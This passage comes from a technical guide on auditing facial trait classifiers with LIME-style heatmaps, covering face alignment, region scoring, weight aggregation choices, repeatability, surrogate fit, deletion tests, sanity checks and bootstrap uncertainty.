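where $A$ is the set of photographs, $|A|$ is their number, $L_i$ is the LIME image for photograph $X_i$, and $T$ is the transformation that takes the landmarks of $X_i$ to the reference face. They computed this average at three levels for their expression classifiers: about 100 photographs per expression for one training run, 500 for the five runs of one network, and 6,000 for all twelve networks. An auditor with one classifier to examine needs the first level. The second shows which features of the map survive retraining, if the developer can supply several runs. The third describes no classifier that anyone could use.

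The choice of photographs matters as much as the formula. Gaya-Morey and colleagues sampled photographs that the network had assigned to the expression, correctly or not, because they wanted to explain the network's own decisions. A model that outputs a score doesn't assign faces to classes, so the auditor has to choose a range of scores. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, trained a classifier on CelebA's "Attractive" label and averaged Grad-CAM maps over the 64 highest-scoring faces in each of four groups, defined by CelebA's age and sex labels. They caution that these averages describe the selected faces, not the whole groups. Sampling from the full range of scores gives a more general picture, and making separate maps for high and low scorers shows whether the two differ.

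### Where the landmark method is weak

None of the 68 detected points are above the eyebrows. The triangles there stretch to the top of the image, so the method does not align hairlines, and weight on the forehead can mix with weight on the hair. There are also no points inside the cheeks, so the method interpolates a cheekbone's position on the reference face from the jaw, eyes, nose and mouth. This is a drawback for trait classifiers that might use cheekbones.

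On a turned head, the triangles on the far side are narrow, and the transformation stretches a few pixels over half of the reference face. Leaving out strongly turned faces avoids this, but the auditor should record how many are removed. Manresa-Yee and colleagues selected 9,522 photographs of people they had labelled female and the same number of people they had labelled male. Their face detection step, which rejected side views and partly hidden faces, kept 75 per cent of the female group and 68 per cent of the male group. If rejection depends on something that also affects the classifier, such as pose or a beard, the maps for the two groups will differ partly because of which photographs were rejected.

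Both papers triangulate every photograph separately, which causes a smaller technical problem. The triangles differ between faces, and triangles that fit together in the photograph may overlap or leave gaps on the reference face. Triangulating the reference face once and reusing that list of corners for every photograph prevents these gaps and overlaps.

The landmark transformation and the averaging do not depend on LIME. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, a study of expression classifiers and age, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) kept both steps but replaced LIME with saliency maps computed from the network's gradients. These maps need one pass through the network instead of more than 1,000, and the researchers cite work that found them more faithful. But computing them requires access to the inside of the network, which an auditor of a commercial service rarely has.

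### A dense alignment with occlusion

John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, replaced the sparse landmarks with a three-dimensional model of the face. A neural network fits the model to the photograph, which gives a large set of surface points, each with a known position on both the photograph and a standard frontal face. The explanations come from occlusion and not from LIME. At each surface point $n$, the program blacks out a small square of the photograph, 15 pixels wide in most of their experiments, and records the drop in the classifier's confidence:

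$$S_n = f(x) - f(x \text{ with square } n \text{ covered})$$

It then adds $S_n$ to every pixel of the matching square on the standard face. Because the squares overlap, a pixel collects many drops, and the number depends on how densely the points lie there. In a frontal view the points crowd together at the sides of the face, where the surface curves away from the camera, and are sparse on the nose. The program corrects for this by dividing each pixel's sum by the number of squares that covered it:

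$$P(q) = \frac{1}{N(q)} \sum_{n \,:\, q \in \text{square } n} S_n$$

If twelve squares cover a pixel at the edge of the cheek and each lowers the confidence by 0.05, the sum is 0.60. If three squares cover a pixel on the nose and each lowers it by 0.15, the sum is 0.45. Dividing each sum by the number of squares covering the pixel gives 0.05 for the cheek and 0.15 for the nose. In the researchers' example, the nose stood out on the map only after they made this correction. The map for the whole model is the plain average of $P$ over all photographs.

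Occlusion covers one spot at a time, while LIME's default masks hide about half of the face at once, so the two methods measure different things. In the three-patch example above, covering only the eyes lowers the output by 0.6, but the unweighted LIME fit gives them a weight of 0.5. An auditor can still use the dense alignment with LIME by mapping LIME's weights onto the standard face instead of occlusion's drops in output.

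John and colleagues applied the method to networks for five tasks. The map for head pose highlighted the nose, whose position in the image changes as the head turns, and the map for age was spread over much of the face. The gender classifier's map highlighted the corners of the eyes, which led them to suspect that the classifier relied on make-up. They also compared averaging without alignment, with photographs aligned by a few key points, and with the dense model. Darkening the regions highlighted by the dense version reduced the classifier's confidence most. The comparison did not include landmark triangles, so it does not show that the dense model is better than they are. Alignment was also not the only difference between the versions, because the dense one covered only points on the face, while the other two slid a square over the whole image.

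The face model has no hair, hats or background, so auditing a classifier that relies on any of them requires another method. Turned heads are also a problem. The published procedure doesn't remove hidden points, so a point on the far cheek can be assigned the drop caused by covering whatever is in front of it.

The researchers averaged between 100 and 10,000 maps for a face recognition network to find out how many photographs are enough. The main pattern was clear with 100 photographs, and the map hardly changed after 1,000. This evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that face networks consistently rely on a few features, because an average settles as the sample grows even if the individual maps disagree, and theirs varied widely. These sample sizes are a reasonable starting point for auditing a trait classifier, but LIME adds its own sampling noise. A direct check is to split the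 photographs into two random halves, average the maps in each half, and increase the sample until the two averages match closely.

### Region tables

An auditor who only wants to know how much the eyes, mouth or hair matter can use a table instead of a reference face. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) divides each photograph into 19 regions, including skin, hair, eyebrows, eyes, nose, lips, ears, neck, background, eyeglasses, earrings, necklaces and hats. A segmentation model draws the regions on every photograph if the dataset does not supply them. Because each region has its own outline on each face, differences in pose and proportions matter much less.

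FaceX starts from a Grad-CAM map $G_i$ with values between 0 and 1. For face $i$ and region $r$, it averages the map over the pixels $M_{ir}$ of that region, and then averages the results over the $N_r$ faces on which the region is present:

$$\text{score}_r = \frac{1}{N_r} \sum_{i} \left( \frac{1}{|M_{ir}|} \sum_{u \in M_{ir}} G_i(u) \right)$$

Dividing by $N_r$ has a large effect on the scores of accessories. If 50 of 1,000 people wear earrings and the earrings average 0.6 on those faces, dividing by $N_r = 50$ gives a score of 0.6, while dividing by all 1,000 faces gives 0.03. The first score measures how strongly earrings matter when someone wears them, and the second measures how much they contribute to the classifier's behaviour overall. A table should state which score it reports and how many faces each row is based on.

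FaceX also displays the small image squares with the highest values in each region. For a classifier that had learned to use smiles, the top squares from the mouth region showed smiling mouths. The squares suggest what the classifier may respond to, but they do not prove it because they are only the most extreme cases.

To test the method, Sarridis and colleagues trained gender and age classifiers on data in which one attribute, such as blond hair or a necklace, matched the target 99 per cent of the time. They then checked where that attribute's region ranked among the 19. It came first in six of twelve tests and had an average rank of 2.25. The method did worst on two gender classifiers. The correct region ranked sixth for eyeglasses, behind the eyes, eyebrows and nose, and fifth for earrings. When two attributes matched the target, the higher-ranked region had an average rank of 1.25 and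 the other 6.67.

A low rank could mean that the method made an error, or that it correctly showed the classifier ignoring the planted attribute and using an easier one it had learned. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody knows which region the classifier used. Grad-CAM's coarse resolution could also explain part of the result for eyeglasses, because a blurred map would spread the highlighting of a thin frame onto the eyes behind it.

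With LIME, the auditor has to assign patches to regions, and patches often cross the borders. One solution is to divide each weight in proportion to the overlap:

$$R_{ir} = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\, \frac{|J_{ij} \cap M_{ir}|}{|J_{ij}|}$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is patch $j$ on face $i$ and $\beta_{ij}$ is its weight. A patch with a weight of 0.20 that lies three quarters on the lips and one quarter on the chin adds 0.15 to the lips and 0.05 to the chin. The formula assumes that the effect is uniform within the patch, which cannot be confirmed with LIME. This assumption is unnecessary if the patches follow the region borders.

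### Signed, absolute or positive weights

Before averaging, the auditor has to decide what to keep from each explanation. This choice alone can change which region comes first. Consider four faces on which a trait classifier uses the eyes strongly, but in different directions:

| | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Mouth | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

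The four usual rules give four different summaries:

| Rule | Eyes | Mouth | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of signed weights | 0 | 0.2 | Mouth |
| Mean of absolute weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | Eyes |
| Mean of positive weights, negative ones set to 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tie |
| Share of faces on which the region has the highest weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

The signed mean shows which regions raise the score on average. In this example it is zero for the eyes, even though they have the largest effect on every face, because they raise the score for some people and lower it for others. This pattern is likely in a trait classifier, because the faces it has to separate all have eyes. The absolute mean shows which regions move the score, but not in which direction. Both maps can be made from the same heatmaps, so it makes sense to publish both. A region that is bright on the absolute map but blank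 on the signed one is worth examining face by face.

*NormLime* (2019), a method for combining many LIME explanations into one list of important features, uses absolute values. It also gives more weight to explanations in which the feature is important relative to the others. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes tables with one row per image segment, which work with LIME and other methods. It averages the values within each segment before taking the absolute value. If the upper lip has a value of +0.2 and an equally large lower lip has −0.2, a segment for the whole mouth gets 0 under this rule, but would get 0.2 if the absolute values were taken first.

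Random errors in LIME's weights cancel out when the auditor averages signed weights over many faces, but not when the auditor averages absolute weights, which are never negative. If LIME's standard error is 0.013, a region with no effect will have an absolute average of about 0.01, no matter how many faces the auditor adds. That is negligible next to a weight of 0.4, but it is a fifth of 0.05, a typical weight for a small patch. Running LIME several times on each face and averaging the signed weights before taking absolute values reduces this error.

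Positive-only maps are common in the literature, partly because they are easy to read. Grad-CAM's calculation discards negative values, so the FaceX scores are positive-only too. Showing only the evidence for "happiness" makes sense for an expression classifier with six classes. But when a classifier gives a single score for competence or attractiveness, the regions that lower a face's score are at least as relevant to an audit as those that raise it.

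Manresa-Yee and colleagues kept only the five most important patches per face. If each of these patches counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the average at each spot is the share of faces on which it was among the top five. This average is easy to interpret, and a few faces with very large weights can't dominate it. But a patch with a weight of 0.40 counts as much as one with 0.05, and a region that always comes sixth never appears. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that LIME offers no rule for how many patches to display, so the auditor should check whether the map looks similar with three or ten. Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe the values in their averaged heatmaps as probabilities that the network uses a pixel, which fits an average of zeros and ones but not an average of graded weights.

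### Correcting for area

Large regions tend to collect more weight because they contain more pixels. Suppose the patches on the cheeks have a total weight of 0.30 and cover 15 per cent of the face, while those on the eyes have a total weight of 0.20 and cover 4 per cent. The cheeks have the larger total, but the eyes have more weight per percentage point of area, at 0.05 compared with 0.02.

Both rankings are correct, but the total approximates how much the score depends on the whole region, while the weight per unit of area shows where the classifier is most sensitive to a patch of fixed size. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025), a face recognition study, lists each region's share of the area that supported the recognition. For one model, the "face" category took between 45 and 60 per cent, depending on the threshold, and eyeglasses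 about 1 per cent. Without the size of each region and the number of people who wear glasses, a reader cannot tell whether the model relied on facial skin or whether skin just covered a large area.

Dividing by area magnifies errors in tiny regions. A region that covers half a per cent of the face and has a weight of 0.01, which could be pure noise, scores 0.02 per percentage point, the same as the cheeks. Merging very small regions helps, as does printing the standard error next to each value.

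Patch size affects a heatmap's colours even before anyone computes regional totals. The usual method, which Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues followed, gives every pixel in a patch the weight of the whole patch. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, for a linear classifier, this weight is a sum over the patch's pixels. Splitting a uniform cheek into two equal patches therefore gives each patch half the weight, and the cheek looks half as bright although the classifier is the same. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw the patches themselves, reports that image noise can produce patches of very unequal size and so change which areas LIME marks as relevant. Dividing each patch's weight by its pixel count before painting removes the effect of patch size for linear classifiers and reduces it for others whose output depends on many small contributions.

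After that division, the values are weights per pixel, so they need to be rescaled when a triangle changes size on the reference face. If a triangle covers 200 pixels in the photograph and 1,000 on the reference face, copying the values multiplies its total weight by five. Multiplying them by 200/1,000 restores the total. For a region table, adding up the weights on the original photograph is simpler because it doesn't require the transformation.

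### Rescaling each face before averaging

Some classifiers give large attribution weights on a few faces and small ones on the rest, and those few faces then dominate the average. Many studies prevent this by stretching each map to run from 0 to 1:

$$h' = \frac{h - \min(h)}{\max(h) - \min(h)}$$

With signed weights, this formula can map zero to a different value on each face. A patch with no effect gets 0.25 on a face whose weights run from −0.2 to 0.6, but 0.5 on a face whose weights run from −0.4 to 0.4. The average then mixes different zero points, so a moderately bright area may be one that the classifier ignores. Dividing each weight by the sum of the absolute weights on that face, $\beta_j / \sum_k |\beta_k|$, also puts faces on a common scale, but it keeps zero at zero and preserves the signs and ratios of the weights.

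Any rescaling gives faces with negligible weights the same influence as faces with large ones. If one face has weights of 0.40 for the eyes and 0.10 for the mouth, and another has 0.01 and 0.03, the plain averages are 0.205 for the eyes and 0.065 for the mouth. Dividing each face's weights by their sum before averaging changes these to 0.525 and 0.475, nearly a tie, although the second face's weights are so small that sampling noise could account for them.

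*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* notes that only the ratios among an explanation's coefficients matter, not their scale. That is reasonable for a single heatmap viewed on its own. The scale does matter when heatmaps are averaged across faces. If the output is a rating from 1 to 5, a weight of 0.4 means that showing the patch raises the rating by about 0.4 points. The plain average is therefore the better default for a model that outputs a score. Rescaling is more useful when the auditor can get only probabilities, because very confident predictions flatten the weights. With either method, leaving out faces whose weights are no larger than the differences between repeated LIME runs keeps noisy heatmaps from counting as much as reliable ones.

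### What an average hides

Even a perfectly aligned and scaled average cannot show whether the classifier treats all faces alike. A classifier with LIME weights of 0.2 for the eyes and 0.2 for the mouth on every face has the same averaged heatmap, signed or absolute, as one with a weight of 0.4 for the eyes alone on half of the faces and 0.4 for the mouth alone on the other half. The second classifier might be using glasses for people who wear them and smiles for everyone else, and covering the mouth would not change its ratings for half of the people.

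Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues observed something similar with their two verification networks. The averaged heatmaps were alike, with the nose and the area between the eyes most prominent. On individual photographs, the two networks' maps typically differed by about 0.02 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The networks had error rates of 3.75 and 3.84 per cent separately, and 3.44 per cent when their scores were combined. The improvement was clearest in comparisons involving a profile view, where the heatmaps also differed most. This is consistent with the networks using partly different information, although combining two imperfect models often helps anyway.

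John and colleagues treat the variation between individual maps mainly as a nuisance caused by pose, lighting and covered features, which averaging removes. Some of it surely is, but if a classifier relies on the forehead only under harsh light, that is part of its behaviour, and averaging hides it. Sabater-Gárriz, Gaya-Morey and colleagues (2024), in *Automated facial recognition system using deep learning for pain assessment*, used landmark-aligned LIME averages to compare ten networks that detect pain. Three of the networks relied heavily on the forehead to predict "no pain" on photographs of people with cerebral palsy, but not on the standard pain databases. The maps for two of the best-performing networks barely changed. The cerebral palsy set has only 109 photographs, so chance may explain part of the shift, but an average from one collection of faces does not always carry over to another.

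The remedy is to keep the table of regional weights for every face and to report more than the mean. The standard deviation of each region's weight distinguishes the two classifiers in the example, since it is 0 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The auditor can learn more by sorting the faces into clusters with similar weights, averaging each cluster separately, and looking at its photographs to see what they have in common.

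## Checking that the map describes the classifier

LIME returns weights even when its surrogate imitates the classifier badly, and averaging a thousand poor explanations still produces a smooth heatmap with some bright regions. The easiest checks repeat LIME on the same photographs. A deletion test needs new masked images, and negative controls need another model. Running the checks in this order makes sense because a map that changes from one run to the next is not worth testing further.

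### Repeatability

To find out how much of a map is sampling noise, the auditor can take about 50 faces, fix the superpixels and run LIME ten times on each face with new random masks. Adding up the weights in each facial region gives ten rankings of the regions per face. Kendall's W measures how well the rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For $m$ runs and $d$ regions,

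$$W = \frac{12\sum_{j=1}^{d}(S_j-\bar S)^2}{m^2(d^3-d)}$$

where $S_j$ is the sum of region $j$'s ranks over all runs and $\bar S$ is the average of those sums. Suppose that two runs rank the eyes first, the mouth second and the nose third, and that a third run swaps the eyes and the mouth. The rank sums are 4, 5 and 9, their average is 6, and $W$ is 12 × 14 / 216 = 0.78.

As *BayLIME* (2020) points out, this measure cannot distinguish explanations with the same ranking but different weights, so the auditor should also report how much each region's weight varies between runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two measures for this purpose. As *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes them, the Variables Stability Index compares which features the runs select, and the Coefficients Stability Index compares the weights they assign. The lime package keeps all image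 patches by default, so the Variables Stability Index is informative for images only if the auditor keeps just the top few.

Published measurements of LIME's consistency between runs differ widely. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 general photographs and found an average $W$ of 0.889 for the ten patches with the largest weights. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, applied LIME to a classifier of scanned documents. The average rank correlation between pairs of runs, across all patches, was 0.43 with quickshift and 0.79 with SLIC, another superpixel algorithm.

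Without ties, $W$ converts to an average rank correlation of $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of runs, so a $W$ of 0.889 over ten runs corresponds to 0.88. The remaining gap probably comes partly from which patches each team counted, since many patches have weights near zero and their order is mostly noise. An audit will draw conclusions about facial regions, so agreement on regions is the most useful figure.

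More masks improve agreement, but an auditor can't know in advance how many are enough. In an example from *S-LIME* (2021) using a classifier of breast cancer data, even the top three features changed order between runs. The paper's method automatically adds samples until the selection of features is stable. An auditor can do the same by hand, doubling the number of masks until the rankings stop changing. It is a bad sign if the leading region still changes from run to run, or if a region's weight varies between runs by as much as the gap to the next region. However, good agreement shows only that the noise is small, and fixing the random seed gives a $W$ of exactly 1 even for a meaningless map.

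### Surrogate fit

The attribution weights describe the surrogate, so they are informative about the classifier only if the surrogate imitates it well. The usual measure is the weighted $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i - g(z_i))^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

As before, $y_i$ is the classifier's output, $g(z_i)$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\pi_i$ is the image's weight. The weighted average output is $\bar y$. A value of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting $\bar y$.

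The closest published case to a trait classifier is in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026). The researchers took six networks trained for other tasks and, without changing them, added a small model to each to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. Trait classifiers are often built the same way, though these images were not specifically faces. The average $R^2$ of LIME's surrogate models ranged from about 0.43 to 0.60 across the networks. The researchers call this moderate and advise caution, and they state that the coefficients of a badly fitting surrogate cannot serve as explanations.

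A high $R^2$ can also be an artefact. With $d$ patches and $n$ equally weighted masks, ordinary regression reaches an $R^2$ of about $d/n$ even when the outputs are pure noise. For 300 patches and 1,000 masks, that is 0.30. This effect would produce the pattern in Telnoff and colleagues' results. As they divided the page into finer grids around the text, from 10 × 10 to 30 × 10 cells, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.29 while agreement between runs fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Computing $R^2$ on a few hundred extra masks that the regression has not used avoids the problem.

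No study has established a minimum $R^2$. The auditor should therefore choose a cut-off before looking at the maps, exclude the faces below it, and publish the number excluded and the distribution of $R^2$. Comparing the average map with and without those faces shows whether the cut-off affects the result. If most of the excluded faces belong to one demographic group, the remaining map mainly describes the other groups, and the audit should report this as a finding.

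A LIME surrogate can predict the scores of masked images fairly well and still leave the location of the important regions uncertain. When Re Depaolini and Hasson combined their models into one predictor, LIME's surrogate reached an $R^2$ of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps they made by covering one spot at a time. They concluded that LIME was not a viable substitute in their case. Some disagreement is expected because LIME hides many patches at once and used a different fill, so the result does not prove that either map was wrong.

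### Another fill and another patch size

The auditor can repeat the earlier comparison of two fills with a second patch size, which gives four region tables. If a region's weight changes sign between tables, the auditor can't justify a claim that the region raises or lowers the classifier's score.

Telnoff and colleagues found that dividing an image into different patches can reveal a cue that other patches hide. They knew their document classifier could use a shortcut, the identification codes printed on many pages. Patches drawn around blocks of text exposed its use of these codes, which superpixels often obscured. On a face, the equivalent would be patches drawn around the eyebrows, lips or spectacles.

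Agreement between fills is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can all fail in the same way. Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing the fill colour on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and LIME never ranked the plaster first. Patch size may matter less for the broad pattern. When John and colleagues enlarged the black square in their occlusion method, the map of a face became fuzzier but kept its general pattern. They showed this for a single photograph, so the test is worth repeating on the classifier under audit.

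Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the choices made in computing it, and that researchers should report those choices with every heatmap. For LIME on faces, that means reporting at least the fill, the segmentation, the number of masks and the kernel width.

### The deletion test

If the classifier relies on a region, hiding it should change the score more than hiding other parts of the face. To test an averaged heatmap, the auditor takes faces that did not go into the average, hides the region with the highest positive weight on each, and records the fall in the score. Hiding randomly chosen areas of the same size on the same faces gives the comparison:

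$$\Delta = \big[f(x) - f(x_{-\text{top}})\big] - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[f(x) - f(x_{-\text{random},b})\big]$$

Suppose a face scores 3.4 on a five-point attractiveness scale. With the eyes hidden it scores 2.9, and with random areas of equal size hidden it scores 3.3 on average. The score drops by 0.5 and 0.1, so $\Delta$, the difference between the drops, is 0.4. If $\Delta$ is close to zero across the test faces, hiding the regions the map highlights lowers the score about as much as hiding random areas. Hiding regions with negative weights should raise the score.

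The random areas must lie on the face, because masking almost any part of a face will affect the classifier more than masking the background. They should also have a similar shape, since twenty scattered holes may disturb a network more than one block.

Many studies extend the test to a whole ranking. They hide the patches one after another, starting with the most important, and compute the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A good map should give a low value. The insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the most important patches first, so a good map should give a high value. In a comparison of explanation methods for object classifiers, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports an insertion score of 0.714 for LIME on one network, against 0.352 for a random map. But a map that marks the centre of the picture scored 0.577, about 60 per cent of the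 way from the random map to LIME. Face crops are centred even more consistently than photographs of objects. A fixed map of the middle of the face is therefore a useful second comparison, and a LIME map that scores no better adds little.

A low deletion score on its own can be misleading. With quickshift, Telnoff and colleagues measured a deletion score of 0.073 but an insertion score of only 0.080, so revealing the supposedly important patches hardly restored the classifier's confidence. The most likely explanation is that confidence collapsed whenever any large part of the page was black. With patches around the text, the deletion score was 0.031 and the insertion score was 0.764, which is what a good map should produce.

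The main weakness of the test is that a face with covered eyes, like LIME's own masked images, is unlike the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Covering random areas for comparison removes part of this effect, but a missing eye may differ more from the training data than a missing patch of cheek. Lindl and colleagues measured how far masked images depart from real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that an image network extracts from two sets of pictures. The distance was 30.5 for LIME's default fill, 6.7 for a recent inpainting model and 56.5 for an older one, so inpainting reduces the problem only if the model is good. Inpainting also made LIME slightly less repeatable ($W$ of 0.852 instead of 0.889) and nearly tripled the computing time.

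A deletion test can also be circular if it alters the image in much the same way as the method that produced the heatmap. John and colleagues darkened each photograph in proportion to the heatmap, after scaling all heatmaps to the same total so that no method gained by highlighting a larger area. On classifiers of identity, gender, age, head pose and expression, their maps lowered confidence more than Grad-CAM and two related methods. However, their maps came from covering parts of the face with black squares, so the test measured something close to what the method had already measured. LIME has the same advantage if the auditor deletes regions with the fill that LIME used, so a different fill makes the test more demanding.

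A good score also doesn't establish that a map shows the reasons for a prediction. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes maps designed as a counterexample to these tests. On average, these maps scored better than Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion for three object classifiers. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, also describes severe limitations of tests based on removing features. The deletion test is therefore more useful for identifying bad maps than for confirming that a map is good.

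### Shuffled labels and random weights

A heatmap of a face nearly always looks plausible because people expect the eyes and mouth to matter. Negative controls test whether the same bright regions would appear for a model that has learned nothing about the trait. The idea comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which studied gradient-based explanations. Its first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The second trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, though it did no better than chance on new images.

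Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, another gradient method, produced practically the same maps from random networks as from trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a classifier. Maps from some other methods still looked similar after the weights were randomized, but their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals, and the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero. Such a change can be missed by someone who only looks at the maps or compares absolute values.

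*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests LIME by comparing its maps for trained object classifiers with its maps for the same networks after randomising their convolutional and linear layers. On two of the three networks, the outlines in the maps hardly changed, with a correlation of about 0.86, but the rank correlation of the absolute values was only about 0.25. The outlines persist because LIME draws its superpixels from the photograph. On the third network, the randomised model's output no longer depended on the superpixels, and LIME correctly returned a blank map. Two maps of the same face will look alike simply because they share superpixels, so an auditor should compare the region weights.

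For a trait classifier, the two controls test different sources of a false pattern. A network with random weights has learned nothing about faces, so any consistent pattern in its map must come from the photographs and the procedure, including segmentation, contrast with the fill, alignment and averaging. For example, dark eyes and red lips differ strongly from a skin-coloured fill, so covering them can change the output of even an untrained network. Stretching each map to run from 0 to 1 would make negligible weights look large, so it should be avoided here.

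Shuffling the trait labels also tests the face embedding. When the classifier is a small model on top of a network trained to recognise people, that network probably responds strongly to the eyes, whichever trait the small model scores. If the auditor refits the small model to shuffled attractiveness ratings and the eyes still dominate the absolute map, their prominence may reflect how the embedding describes faces and have little to do with attractiveness.

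Several shuffles are needed because each gives a slightly different model. With 19 shuffles, a region chosen in advance has a one in twenty chance of exceeding all 19 control values if the real labels make no difference. This takes little compute when only the small model needs refitting, but much more when the developer trained the whole network. A small model fitted to shuffled ratings tends to have smaller weights and give every face nearly the same score. Dividing each map by the standard deviation of its model's scores makes the comparison fairer.

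If a pattern also appears in the controls, the real classifier may still use that region. A heatmap can highlight the eyes both because the classifier depends on them and because of an artefact, so only the excess over the control is evidence that the classifier uses the eyes to judge the trait. Later work has also shown that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that two methods that seemed to differ under the original test both passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the model.

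The multi-object experiments suggest a positive control for faces. The auditor trains the same kind of network to detect eyeglasses, a label CelebA annotators almost always agree on, and runs the whole procedure on that network. If the averaged map does not highlight the eye region, something is wrong with the procedure.

An auditor of a commercial service cannot randomise the weights or retrain the model. Running the controls on a substitute model still tests the segmentation, fill and averaging, but not the service's own embedding.

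### Resampling people

A region's average weight depends on which people are in the sample, and a bootstrap estimates this uncertainty. The auditor randomly draws people from the original sample, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, then averages each region's weights. Repeating this about 2,000 times gives a set of averages for each region, and the middle 95 per cent form an approximate confidence interval. The calculation uses the saved table of weights, so the auditor doesn't need to run LIME again.

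The unit of analysis must be the person, because several photographs of one person, or edited copies of one photograph, are not independent evidence. Suppose an auditor has 50 people and 20 edited versions of each. The weight of the mouth varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between versions of one person with a standard deviation of 0.02. Treating the 1,000 images as independent gives a standard error of 0.003 for the mean weight. The correct value is about 0.014, more than four times as large. The same mistake is easy to make with CelebA, which has about 20 photographs per celebrity.

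To compare two regions, the auditor should compute the difference between their weights in every resample. If the interval for that difference includes zero, the auditor cannot tell from the data which region matters more. The auditor should also use a different random seed for each face and record it. If every face has the same masks, LIME's sampling errors may be similar across faces, and resampling people will not reveal them.

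This interval applies to one trained model. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten versions of each of their models with different starting values and different divisions of the data. The LIME maps of the ten versions had an average correlation between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the underlying network. A developer's next version may therefore have a somewhat different map even with the same design.

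### How LIME compares with other methods on faces

Published comparisons of explanation methods on faces cover classifiers of expression, age and gender, and do not settle which method is most faithful. Lorch, Gebele and Brune (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, explained expression classifiers with LIME and with SHAP, a method that credits each part of the input with its average effect when added to different combinations of the other parts. They found SHAP's maps more consistent and reliable on two standard collections of facial expressions. They emphasise that SHAP's maps highlighted the mouth, eyes and cheeks, in line with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible muscle movements. That makes the maps plausible to an expert, but a classifier can succeed with cues that no expert would choose, and a faithful map would then look wrong. There is no comparable catalogue to check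 against for attractiveness or competence.

The order can be reversed on object classifiers. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* reports an insertion score of 0.714 for LIME and 0.645 for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also works by masking. The two studies used different images and criteria, so neither ranking necessarily applies to a trait classifier.

An older comparison looks much worse for LIME. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, trained a classifier on CelebA that sorted faces into eight classes by age, sex and smiling. Their method, CEM-MAF, searches for a small set of superpixels that is enough to produce the original prediction when everything else is hidden. They divided each face into 200 superpixels and compared the sets that three methods selected:

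| Method | Average superpixels selected | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| CEM-MAF | 16.0 | 100% |
| LIME | 75.1 | 30% |
| Grad-CAM | 17.6 | 30% |

CEM-MAF's perfect result is guaranteed, because it keeps adding superpixels until the prediction matches. LIME has a different aim, and its averages over half-hidden faces don't ensure that the positive patches alone will reproduce the prediction. The 30 per cent result is still a reason not to describe LIME's highlighted patches as "what the classifier needs to see". On photographs of skin lesions, LIME's selections preserved the prediction every time, so the failure was specific to the face classifier or its images. All the percentages in the study are multiples of ten, which may mean that the test sets were small.

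Explanation methods commonly disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Developers can also build models that cause such methods to produce misleading explanations, so passing every check does not rule out deliberate concealment.

No method can be assumed correct in general, so a second one is most useful for testing specific findings. The simplest is occlusion, which hides one facial region at a time and takes about ten extra images per face. If both methods rank the eyes as most important, that finding does not depend on LIME hiding half the face at once. If they disagree, the effect of the eyes probably depends on what else is visible, which the auditor can test by hiding regions in pairs.

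## A worked case: six trait models trained on computer-generated faces

Most of the averaged heatmaps described so far explain classifiers of expression, gender or identity. In *A Set of Distinct Facial Traits Learned by Machines*, Steed and Caliskan (2021) applied LIME to models of six trait impressions: attractiveness, competence, dominance, extroversion, likeability and trustworthiness. They were testing whether the features that a standard face recognition network extracts can also predict first impressions. They credit a reviewer with the idea of averaging the heatmaps. The averaged heatmaps highlight the regions most people would expect, but the models predicted impressions of the same faces badly, so the study is a good test of how far a plausible heatmap can be trusted.

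### The faces and their labels

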